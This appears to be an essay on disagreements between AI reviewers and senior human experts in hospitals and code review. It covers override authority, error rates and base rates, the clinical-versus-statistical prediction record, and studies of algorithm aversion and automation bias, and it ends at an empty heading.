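# When automated reviewers contradict senior human experts: who decides, and how to decide well

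## What is in dispute when a machine and a senior expert disagree

Hospitals, software companies and other organizations now use AI systems to examine cases that professionals also examine. An automated reviewer is software, here usually an AI model, that examines a case and issues its own verdict or warning. Some read chest scans, and others read proposed changes to a company's code. A finding is the reviewer's specific claim that something is wrong, such as a tumour in the scan or a security hole in the code. Sometimes a radiologist or senior engineer looks at the same material and rejects the finding. At other times, the software clears a case and the expert sees a problem. An override is a human decision to set a finding aside and proceed, as when an engineer dismisses a security warning and releases the code. People who argue over "whose judgment wins" in such cases often mean different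 things by the phrase.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) includes an account of one such dispute from Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, Hart was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, followed the protocol and told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and Hart warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician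 who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

All of this is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case, but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that supports its care teams' judgment and does not supersede it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as *Incident 1374* (2026). Its entry is based only on that one article and identifies neither the date nor the alert system. Neither source reports whether the woman had sepsis.

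### Being right, deciding, and taking the blame

Who was right, who had the authority to decide, and who would have answered for a bad result are three separate questions.

Hart had a respectable medical argument. The American Board of Emergency Medicine advises its doctors that the total amount of fluid should depend on the patient's volume status and on factors such as renal failure (ABEM (2025)). That does not show that the fluids would have harmed this woman. Murali, in *Fluid Administration in End-Stage Renal Disease for Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, points out that patients with failed kidneys can look overloaded with fluid while their blood vessels hold too little of it. Murali also cites studies in which such patients did about equally well with and without the full standard dose. Because the full dose brought no visible benefit, those studies give the charge nurse little support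 either, and it remains unclear who was right.

Who could decide is a separate question. The physician held the decision right, which is the authority, given by rule or by rank, to determine what happens next, so the physician's order ended the argument. American rules on sepsis care put a similar division in writing. Under SEP-1, a federal measure of how well hospitals treat sepsis, the target is 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a person of 70 kilograms. The Quality Reporting Center (2015), which answers hospitals' questions about the measure, called it "not a mandate for care" and told physicians to use their judgment. It added that trials had noted no ill effects from fluids in patients with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease. Since January 2022, according to ICD10monitor's *Important Update*, a hospital can meet the measure with a smaller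 volume if a clinician documents the reason.

Renal failure and concern about fluid overload are both on the list of acceptable reasons that the Quality Reporting Center (2024) gives. The person who documents the reason, however, must be a physician, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant. A bedside nurse without one of those credentials could give exactly the same reason, and it would count only once one of them had written it down. (Hart's account is too vague about dates to tell whether the exception existed at the time.)

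Staff and management may not even agree on who has the right to decide. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story of June 2023, describes a sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe received as an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol, that an override needed a physician's approval, and that a nurse who was wrong could face discipline. Beebe drew the patient's blood, and the test came back negative. But the medical center told the newspaper that the protocol was a recommendation, and that a nurse who overrode an algorithm would face discipline only for something blatantly against standards of care.

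The same article reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union. About a quarter said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These are nurses' accounts of the rules they work under, and a hospital may describe its rules differently, as in Beebe's case.

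Blame is a third matter. Beebe worried about discipline before anyone knew whether the alert was correct. In Henderson, if the woman had gone without fluids and died of septic shock, an investigator would have started with Hart's refusal. If the fluids had filled her lungs, the charge nurse could have pointed to the protocol. A clinician who expects to be blamed for only one kind of mistake has a reason to risk the other, whatever the evidence about the patient, and legal liability can add to that pressure.

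### The fact, its severity and the action

A dispute can be about the fact (is there sepsis?), its severity (how ill is the patient, and how quickly is the illness advancing?) or the action (fluids, dopamine or something else). Hart could object to the fluids without denying that the woman had sepsis. Beebe thought the patient did not have sepsis.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, work through an invented case in which only the action is in dispute. A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor would give no drug and watch the patient closely. The doctor accepts that the scan shows a clot, but has also seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's worries about bleeding, which come from bad experiences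 with these drugs. Both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about the bleeding. The doctor might end up prescribing a shorter course of the drug, which differs from both recommendations.

Cancer is also graded and staged by severity, so a doctor who doubts a finding can revise the stage without rejecting the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues trace such disagreements to what evidence each side has, how much weight each piece deserves, and what the patient values. They also insist that both sides may be wrong, or each partly right, which people overlook when they ask only whose judgment should win. Their example is hypothetical, and they know of no existing AI system that recommends treatment for this condition, so the example cannot show how often disputes take this form in practice.

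Accuracy means something different for a diagnosis than for a treatment recommendation. A later test can often show whether a diagnosis was correct. A treatment recommendation is harder to check this way because the best choice depends partly on which risks the patient would rather take.

Programmers record a similar distinction when they reject a machine's finding. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers code scanning, an automatic search for vulnerabilities and errors in code. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* explains that a developer may close an alert without fixing anything, but must choose or type a reason. A developer who chooses "False positive" disputes the fact. One who accepts that the error exists may argue that it sits in code used only for testing, which is a point about severity, or that a fix would take more effort than it is worth, which is a point about action.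 In August 2026 the company added another reason, "Mitigated", which GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) reserves for real vulnerabilities when an outside control, such as a firewall, reduces the risk. Previously, developers could easily group such cases under "Won't fix".

The choice of label may affect whether a check stays in future analysis. If a hospital recorded Hart's refusal as a false alarm, it would count an error against the sepsis model on a point that Hart may never have disputed.

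### Errors and how to count them

A false positive is a finding where there is no problem, like the alert on Beebe's patient if the negative test was correct. A false negative is a real problem that the reviewer misses, such as a security hole in code it approved. Three more terms describe how often a reviewer makes each kind of error, and a made-up example shows how they fit together.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The base rate, the share of all cases examined that have the problem, is 5 percent. The model flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of real problems that it flags, is 80 percent. The ten it misses are false negatives. The model leaves 855 of the 950 patients without sepsis unflagged, so its specificity, the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged, is 90 percent. The other 95, which it flags,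 are false positives.

A hospital can usually make the model more sensitive by setting it to alert on weaker signs, but this also produces more false alarms. How serious a missed case or a false alarm is depends on the setting. For sepsis screening, the 2026 international guidelines favor two older scoring methods over a quick one known as qSOFA because qSOFA is less sensitive, according to NEJM Clinician's summary.

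All these figures depend on a ground truth, the outcome or reference verdict against which someone scores the reviewer. For a suspected tumour this might be a biopsy, and for a suspected bug, a test that makes the program crash. A disputed action rarely has a ground truth. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the other treatment. The nearest substitute is a trial that compares groups of similar patients, which can show what tends to work but not what was best for the woman in Henderson.

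Adjudication means settling a disputed finding by a further review with a stated procedure. GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning now available* (2025) describes a simple form, in which a developer asks to dismiss an alert and someone else reviews the request. Hart's dispute had no such procedure, at least in the published account, and the physician was within earshot only by chance.

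### How much authority the machine has

The same finding can have different degrees of authority, from advice, to a warning that requires an answer, to a block that someone can override, to a final verdict.

When an automated review is only advice, anyone may ignore it. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, reviews code on this basis by default. It comments on a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and labels each comment high, medium or low in severity, but its review does not count toward the approvals the change requires. The UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot does not replace human code review or responsibility for the quality of the code.

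Hospitals often use the term "soft stop" for a warning that people must answer before they can carry on. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of earlier studies, covers alerts that appear when a physician orders a spinal scan against guidelines. With a soft stop, the physician may continue but has to give a reason.

A block that can be overridden stops the work until someone takes a more demanding step or someone with the right authority agrees. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe hard stops on dangerous orders that a clinician can pass only after, for example, consulting a pharmacist or a medical specialist. In software, GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* describes a setting that an organization can turn on so that only organization owners and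 security managers, not ordinary developers, can dismiss alerts by themselves. GitHub warns that this can cause friction if too few security managers are available to review dismissal requests.

A final verdict takes effect without any human review. Pozzi and colleagues mention software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a case where the AI's output can stand alone as evidence, and they regard such cases as exceptions in medicine. Code review moved closer to this in September 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals, so a project that requires one approval could accept a change that no second person has read. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. For example, a project might let Copilot's approval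 decide changes to its documentation but treat its reviews as advice on its payment system.

The hospital terms are not standard, so a policy that mentions a "hard stop" needs checking for how it defines the term. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that prescribers must respond to before they can move on. Some of those alerts would be soft stops under the definitions in the review of spinal alerts.

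An AI's official authority also doesn't always match what staff experience. The Henderson hospital's general statement makes its AI sound like an adviser, but according to Hart, the alert came as an order because a protocol, and then a charge nurse, backed it.

### Why seniority is only a proxy

Organizations often let the senior person decide, partly because they assume that seniority goes with being right. That assumption has some merit. Pozzi and colleagues defend the trained "gut feeling" that clinicians build up over years of practice, and argue that people who would defer to AI undervalue it. But rank comes with a person's job, while accuracy varies with the kind of case and what the person has been able to observe. The charge nurse, who had the higher rank on that shift, sided with the alert, but Hart had seen the catheter.

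Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, says in Scientific American that models mostly analyze electronic records, so they miss things like how a patient walks or answers questions. Beebe raised a similar objection to a chest sensor that UC Davis tried on her unit. It tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, but Beebe regarded changes in these as late signs of a bleeding stroke, and the sensor could not detect earlier ones such as slurred speech. UC Davis decided against the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

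"If the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse," Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told the magazine. Shah's reason was that nurses know what is really happening. Shah was talking about whom to consult when building AI tools and gave no figures, so the remark is weak evidence about who is right at the bedside. But it is a reason to ask what each person has seen before asking who is senior.

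## Estimating which of the two is right

Rank is a weak guide to who is right, so an organization might instead look at how often each side has been right before. Psychologists began collecting such records long before modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl compared how well trained professionals and statistical formulas make forecasts about people, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend. He found that the formulas were seldom worse and often better.

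### The record on average accuracy

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the earliest study that Meehl found, which dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men who came before the Illinois parole board, such as their age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the points. Two prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Of the men predicted to succeed on parole, 85 percent did so for the first psychiatrist, 80 percent for the second and 86 percent for Burgess's score. Of the men predicted to fail, 30, 51 and 51 percent did, respectively. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score had to classify everyone.

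Later reviews that pooled many such comparisons found that formulas rarely did worse than clinicians, but often did only about as well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average in studies of human health and behavior. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did so in fewer than 6 percent of the 136 comparisons, by Recht's account. Recht also summarizes a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52 percent of 48 comparisons favored statistics, 10 percent favored clinicians, and the rest were about level.

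Newer studies suggest that the size of algorithms' advantage over people depends on the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. They found the same tie, but the algorithm predicted better on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants got no immediate feedback on their answers, and courts and clinics rarely provide such feedback. World politics is harder for algorithms to predict. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, point out that the data are hard to quantify and that it is often unclear which past events count as similar.

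Recht argues that the formulas win almost by definition, because researchers judge both formulas and experts by their average performance. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 will recover. Anyone with only the records can do no better, on average, than to predict recovery for all 100 and be right 70 times. A doctor who predicts that a few will not recover needs information from outside the records to pick them out. Without it, each of those predictions has a 70 percent chance of being wrong.

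This argument assumes a question with a few possible answers, data that a machine can read, and future cases that resemble past ones. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and many disputes about treatment are open-ended. Recht adds that a doctor or judge may consider benefits to the person that the score leaves out.

### What an average implies for one disagreement

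Some psychologists denied that averages apply to individuals. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that a delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of that person's life, not on frequencies in the population. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued the opposite a decade later. If every patient were unique, he reasoned, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either. Hill's point seems right to me, but the average has to come from cases like the one in dispute.

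 For a dispute, those are the cases in which the machine and the expert disagree.

Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, and let *h* be the expert's. Suppose that the question is yes or no, that the two make their errors independently, and that nothing else is known about the case. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right and the expert wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share *h*(1 − *a*). Given a disagreement, the chance that the machine is right is therefore:

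*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If the machine is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no judgments, the expert is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent, then only the machine is right in 18 percent of cases and only the expert is right in 8 percent. They disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the machine is right in 0.18/0.26 of those, or 69 percent. An organization that always backed the machine would still be wrong in almost a third of its disputes.

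Always backing the expert would be worse here, and would make the machine pointless. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes contradicts them. The paper also says that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it could lead them to the right answer.

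### When the problem is rare

The 69 percent figure doesn't account for who raised the alarm, which matters a great deal when real problems are rare. Suppose 1 percent of cases have the problem. The machine has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, while the expert has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. If their errors are independent, 100,000 cases divide as follows.

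| Machine | Expert | Real problems | No problem | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 720 | 495 | 59% |
| Flags | Clears | 180 | 4,455 | 3.9% |
| Clears | Flags | 80 | 9,405 | 0.8% |
| Clears | Clears | 20 | 84,645 | 0.02% |

When the machine flags a case that the expert clears, the problem is real only about 3.9 percent of the time, so the expert is probably right despite being less accurate on both measures. The machine is right in 68 percent of all disagreements, but almost all of its correct calls are cases that it clears and the expert flags.

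This happens because the base rate is low. The machine flags a case and the expert clears it in 18 percent of cases with a real problem and 4.5 percent of cases without one, so this disagreement multiplies the odds of a real problem by four. Here the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99. With the same error rates, the machine would probably be right in such a disagreement only if more than one case in five had the problem.

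Suicide is an example of a rare and grave outcome. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites Belsher and colleagues, who reviewed 17 models and found that the models classified patients accurately overall but had almost no accuracy in predicting a future suicide.

An expert who is probably right may still have good reason to look again. If a further check would catch any real problem, skipping it carries a 3.9 percent chance of a miss. The check is therefore worth doing if a miss costs more than about 26 times as much as the check (1 divided by 0.039), or about $5,150 for a $200 scan. If the scan caught only half of the real problems, the threshold would double to about 52 times. When the expert flags a case and the machine clears it, the threshold is about 119 times, because fewer of those cases involve a real problem.

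The drawbacks of a check include any harm it does, such as complications from a biopsy. It also matters whether the next step is a check or a treatment. A 3.9 percent chance of sepsis might justify a blood test to check for it without justifying treatment with two litres of fluid.

The same distinction applies to the debate over suicide models. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes critics who fear that acting on the models' flags would expose many patients who will never die by suicide to intrusion or coercion. This is a strong objection to confining patients, but a weaker one to phoning them. The critics also fear that a low score would falsely reassure clinicians, though a clinician's own evaluation can be falsely reassuring too.

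### What breaks the calculation

Both calculations assume independent errors, but a blurred scan may mislead both the machine and the radiologist. In the earlier example, the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the expert 80 percent, so if they err independently, both are wrong in 2 percent of cases. If both are wrong in 8 percent instead, they disagree less often, and the machine is right in 86 percent of their disagreements. When they agree, they are wrong 9 percent of the time, up from 3 percent. When problems are rare, a flag that the expert rejects is less likely to be real if the two tend to miss the same problems, and more likely to be real if they tend to raise the same false alarms.

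Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between types of case. Suppose the machine is right on 95 percent of ordinary cases but only 70 percent of unusual ones, and a fifth of cases are unusual. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent. If the expert is right 80 percent of the time on both types, the machine is right in 83 percent of disagreements over ordinary cases but only 37 percent over unusual ones. Anyone settling a dispute over an unusual case needs the figure for unusual cases, but a vendor may report only the overall accuracy.

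The cases can also change. If an outbreak raises the base rate in the earlier example from 1 to 5 percent, the chance that a flag rejected by the expert is real rises from 3.9 to about 17 percent. A further check is then worthwhile if missing a real problem would cost more than about 6 times as much as the check, down from 26 times. Error rates can drift too. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An expert's habits can also go out of date, especially after a move to a new hospital or codebase.

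### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert may know a fact that makes the average a poor guide to a particular case. In his example, past behavior gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but anyone who knows that Glotz has a broken leg this Friday will put the chance near zero. The dialysis catheter that Hart noticed may have been such a fact, if the alert system had no record of it.

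Most of the exceptions experts claim are less obvious than a broken leg. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different. If they do worse than the table, Meehl wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore" them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this kind of count for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges often overrode it. The researchers compared the defendants each judge released with those the algorithm would have released at the same overall rate, and estimated how many in each group would miss court or be arrested again. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the defendants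 whom other judges released.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random choice. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm, but they had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, so seniority would not have identified them.

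The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in the outside information they used. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The researchers call this evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive, and it comes from one city.

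Experts in other jobs may do better. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with software that flagged students at risk. The advisers also met the students and learned about their circumstances, such as money troubles and career plans. The researchers tested whether the advisers' choices of help were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. They estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using information outside that data. They stress that passing this test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. The advisers were also choosing how to help, which is different from rejecting a finding.

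An expert who claims a broken-leg exception should therefore be able to name the fact, and someone else should be able to confirm it. The model must not have used that fact already. A doctor who overrides a risk score because the patient is 85 counts age twice if the score includes age. The fact must also be relevant to the point in dispute, as the catheter was to the fluids but not to the diagnosis.

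The new fact also has to be strong enough to outweigh the machine's record. If the machine is right in 90 percent of similar cases, the odds are 9 to 1 in its favor. The expert is then more likely to be right only if the new fact is more than nine times as common when the machine is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that threshold, and an out-of-state address almost certainly doesn't.

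A hunch that the expert cannot explain also fails this test, although it may justify a further check. Frequent exceptions are another warning sign. An engineer who finds a special reason to dismiss every third alert is in effect claiming that the tool is inaccurate, and the team can measure its accuracy directly.

### When experts wrote the answer key

These estimates all depend on accuracy figures, and the ground truth behind those figures is often another expert's opinion.

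Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital for *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), watching managers, themselves radiologists, evaluate five AI tools. The researchers report that all five had high published scores but none met expectations in the hospital's own trials. One tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Its developers had scored it against the average opinion of three radiologists, and the hospital scored it against the average of two of its own. No further test could show which group was right, and one manager said of the usual standard, "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

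Suppose an expert labels a set of scans and is right 80 percent of the time. A perfect machine would score 80 percent against those labels, while a machine that copied all the expert's mistakes would score 100 percent. These scores cannot show that a machine beats the expert who supplied the labels, because every disagreement counts as the machine's error. For the same reason, the hospital's disappointing trials do not prove that its radiologists were better than the tools. A machine trained on experts' labels may also learn their blind spots, which is one way its errors become correlated with theirs.

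Some tools avoid this problem. The developers of a mammogram tool used biopsy results, and those of a breast ultrasound tool used laboratory findings or a diagnosis after a year of follow-up. Against biopsies, the mammogram tool scored 0.93 on a scale where 1.0 is perfect, which was 0.11 above the radiologists. That comparison may have been unfair to the radiologists, who worked without the patients' earlier images that they would normally consult. The hospital's own trials of the two tools then relied mostly on a single radiologist's opinion, partly because better evidence was expensive and hard to get.

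Judging who was right also requires an independent outcome for the disputed cases. If a hospital takes biopsies only when the radiologist is suspicious, nobody finds out what happened to the spots that only the machine flagged, and the radiologist's record looks better than it should. Following up a random sample of the cases that experts closed, with reviewers who do not know what the expert or the machine concluded, would help correct this.

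## How experts respond when a machine contradicts them

Most doctors say they would back human judgment in a disagreement with an AI system. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviews 18 studies in which 64 to 86 percent of physicians and trainees said a doctor in that position would rely on their own judgment or consult a senior colleague. Medical students gave similar answers in *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, where 82.5 percent of 833 students agreed that the physician's view of a treatment should prevail even over a well-tested, accurate algorithm, and 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's view should.

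In experiments, some people show algorithm aversion, giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than they would give the same advice from a person. Others show automation bias, accepting a machine's output even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Professionals make both errors, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Losing confidence after seeing an error

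The first error takes its name from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with about 2,400 people, either visitors to a university laboratory or online workers. In the first experiment, participants played admissions officers at a business school and used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

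One group of participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in this task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both sets of predictions. Of these, 83 percent saw the model do better, but as a group they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Even among those who had seen the model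 do better, the drop in willingness to choose it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested for it.

Confidence ratings suggest why. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human, so the model had to seem better to be chosen even half the time.

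These participants were not experts, and they had to accept or reject the model as a whole, while a radiologist can reject one finding and accept the next. But a professional who works with an automated reviewer every day will see many of its errors, especially when problems are rare. In the earlier example where 1 percent of cases have the problem, about 85 percent of the machine's flags are false alarms, even though the machine is more accurate than the expert. An expert who judges it only by its flags could easily conclude that it is useless.

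### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that laypeople often favor algorithms. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. On average, people moved 45 percent of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from other people. Similar experiments on song rankings and romantic attraction gave the same result.

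The two sets of findings are compatible because people were less willing to choose the algorithm when they had seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen any. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not watched the model were at least as likely to choose it as to choose a human.

The kind of task also matters. *AI Aversion or Appreciation* (2025) pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It explains people's preferences by whether they think AI is more capable than humans at the task, and whether they think the task needs personalization, meaning attention to the individual. When people thought AI was more capable and saw no need for personalization, they preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50. According to the paper's supplement, people who rated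 AI as highly capable but thought the task needed personalization still preferred humans by roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

On this account, a doctor might accept an AI system's reading of a scan but resist its choice of treatment. Beebe was appealing to personalization when she complained that the sepsis algorithm ignored her patient's leukaemia. But the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace, because results varied widely even within each type of task and many of the pooled studies asked consumers, patients or job applicants for their views. People also showed a stronger preference for AI in their stated attitudes than in their behavior.

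Experts may also accept one verdict from a machine but resist the opposite one. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues studied investment decisions in financial technology using two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews. An AI system's advice against an investment changed the experts' evaluations significantly, but its advice to invest did not.

The experts believed that AI could apply explicit criteria, which people can write down, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, such as a feel for what makes a venture work. Failing an explicit criterion can be enough to reject an investment, so they found a negative verdict credible. A positive verdict seemed to require both kinds of knowledge, so the experts examined the tacit side themselves and often disagreed with the AI. The researchers did not find this pattern with human advice, so a general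 fear of losses does not explain it.

If the same reasoning applies to code review, an engineer may readily accept a finding that names a broken rule but distrust a machine's verdict that a whole change is safe. None of these studies tested this. To find out, a team would have to measure the two kinds of disagreement separately, because a single override rate would hide any difference.

### Attachment to one's own view

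In a real dispute, the expert has usually formed an opinion already, and that alone makes contrary advice less welcome. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in the airline task. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66 percent chose it over their own. They were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger.

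Confidence also rises when a task feels easy. In one of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of within five. These participants were more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model than the others were, although they rated the model about the same. An expert may likewise reject a machine's finding because they feel confident about a familiar kind of case, even if they have nothing against machines.

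Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, argue that much of what researchers have called algorithm aversion is people's attachment to their own earlier answers. They gave business practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and the other from either another person or an algorithm, and asked them to make their own forecast from the two. The practitioners had no earlier answer to defend, and they showed very little aversion.

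But attachment cannot be the whole explanation. In the last of the 2015 experiments, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and they were still less likely to choose the model after seeing it err. Both effects can influence a senior engineer who rejects a finding about code they approved last week. A colleague who has not yet taken a position would at least not have that attachment.

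### Following a machine that is wrong

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system's labels were wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug actually worked equally well in both groups, with 70 percent of patients recovering if they received it and 20 percent if they did not.

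The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, the average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the other 30. The whole difference came from who got the drug. To discover this, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and do the same for untreated patients.

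In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it higher, perhaps because they saw more recoveries follow a dose.

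Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable reading. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or about how well anyone had tested the AI, so deferring to it may have been sensible at first. This reasoning justifies the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. But the experiment does not show that labels carry more authority when they come from a machine. No comparison group received the same labels from a person, and an earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as the work of an AI.

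In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants a more familiar medical task, classifying 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system advising them had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then made its advice progressively worse. The advice was correct for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

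Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first set to 58 percent in the last. The AI's advice in the last set was always wrong, so a score of 58 percent means they followed it 42 percent of the time. Anyone who had realized it was always wrong could have scored 100 percent by answering the opposite. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it.

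Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Those first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them as the AI got worse. Trust in the AI fell more slowly than this confidence. The researchers tentatively suggest that the 96 percent figure led people to mistakenly doubt themselves instead of the AI.

A real system is unlikely to fail this quickly or completely, and doctors normally know more about a patient than a recording shows. They may also be busier and more tired than volunteers in a quiet room. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that a trained person will notice a failing reviewer just by working with it.

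### What seniority changes

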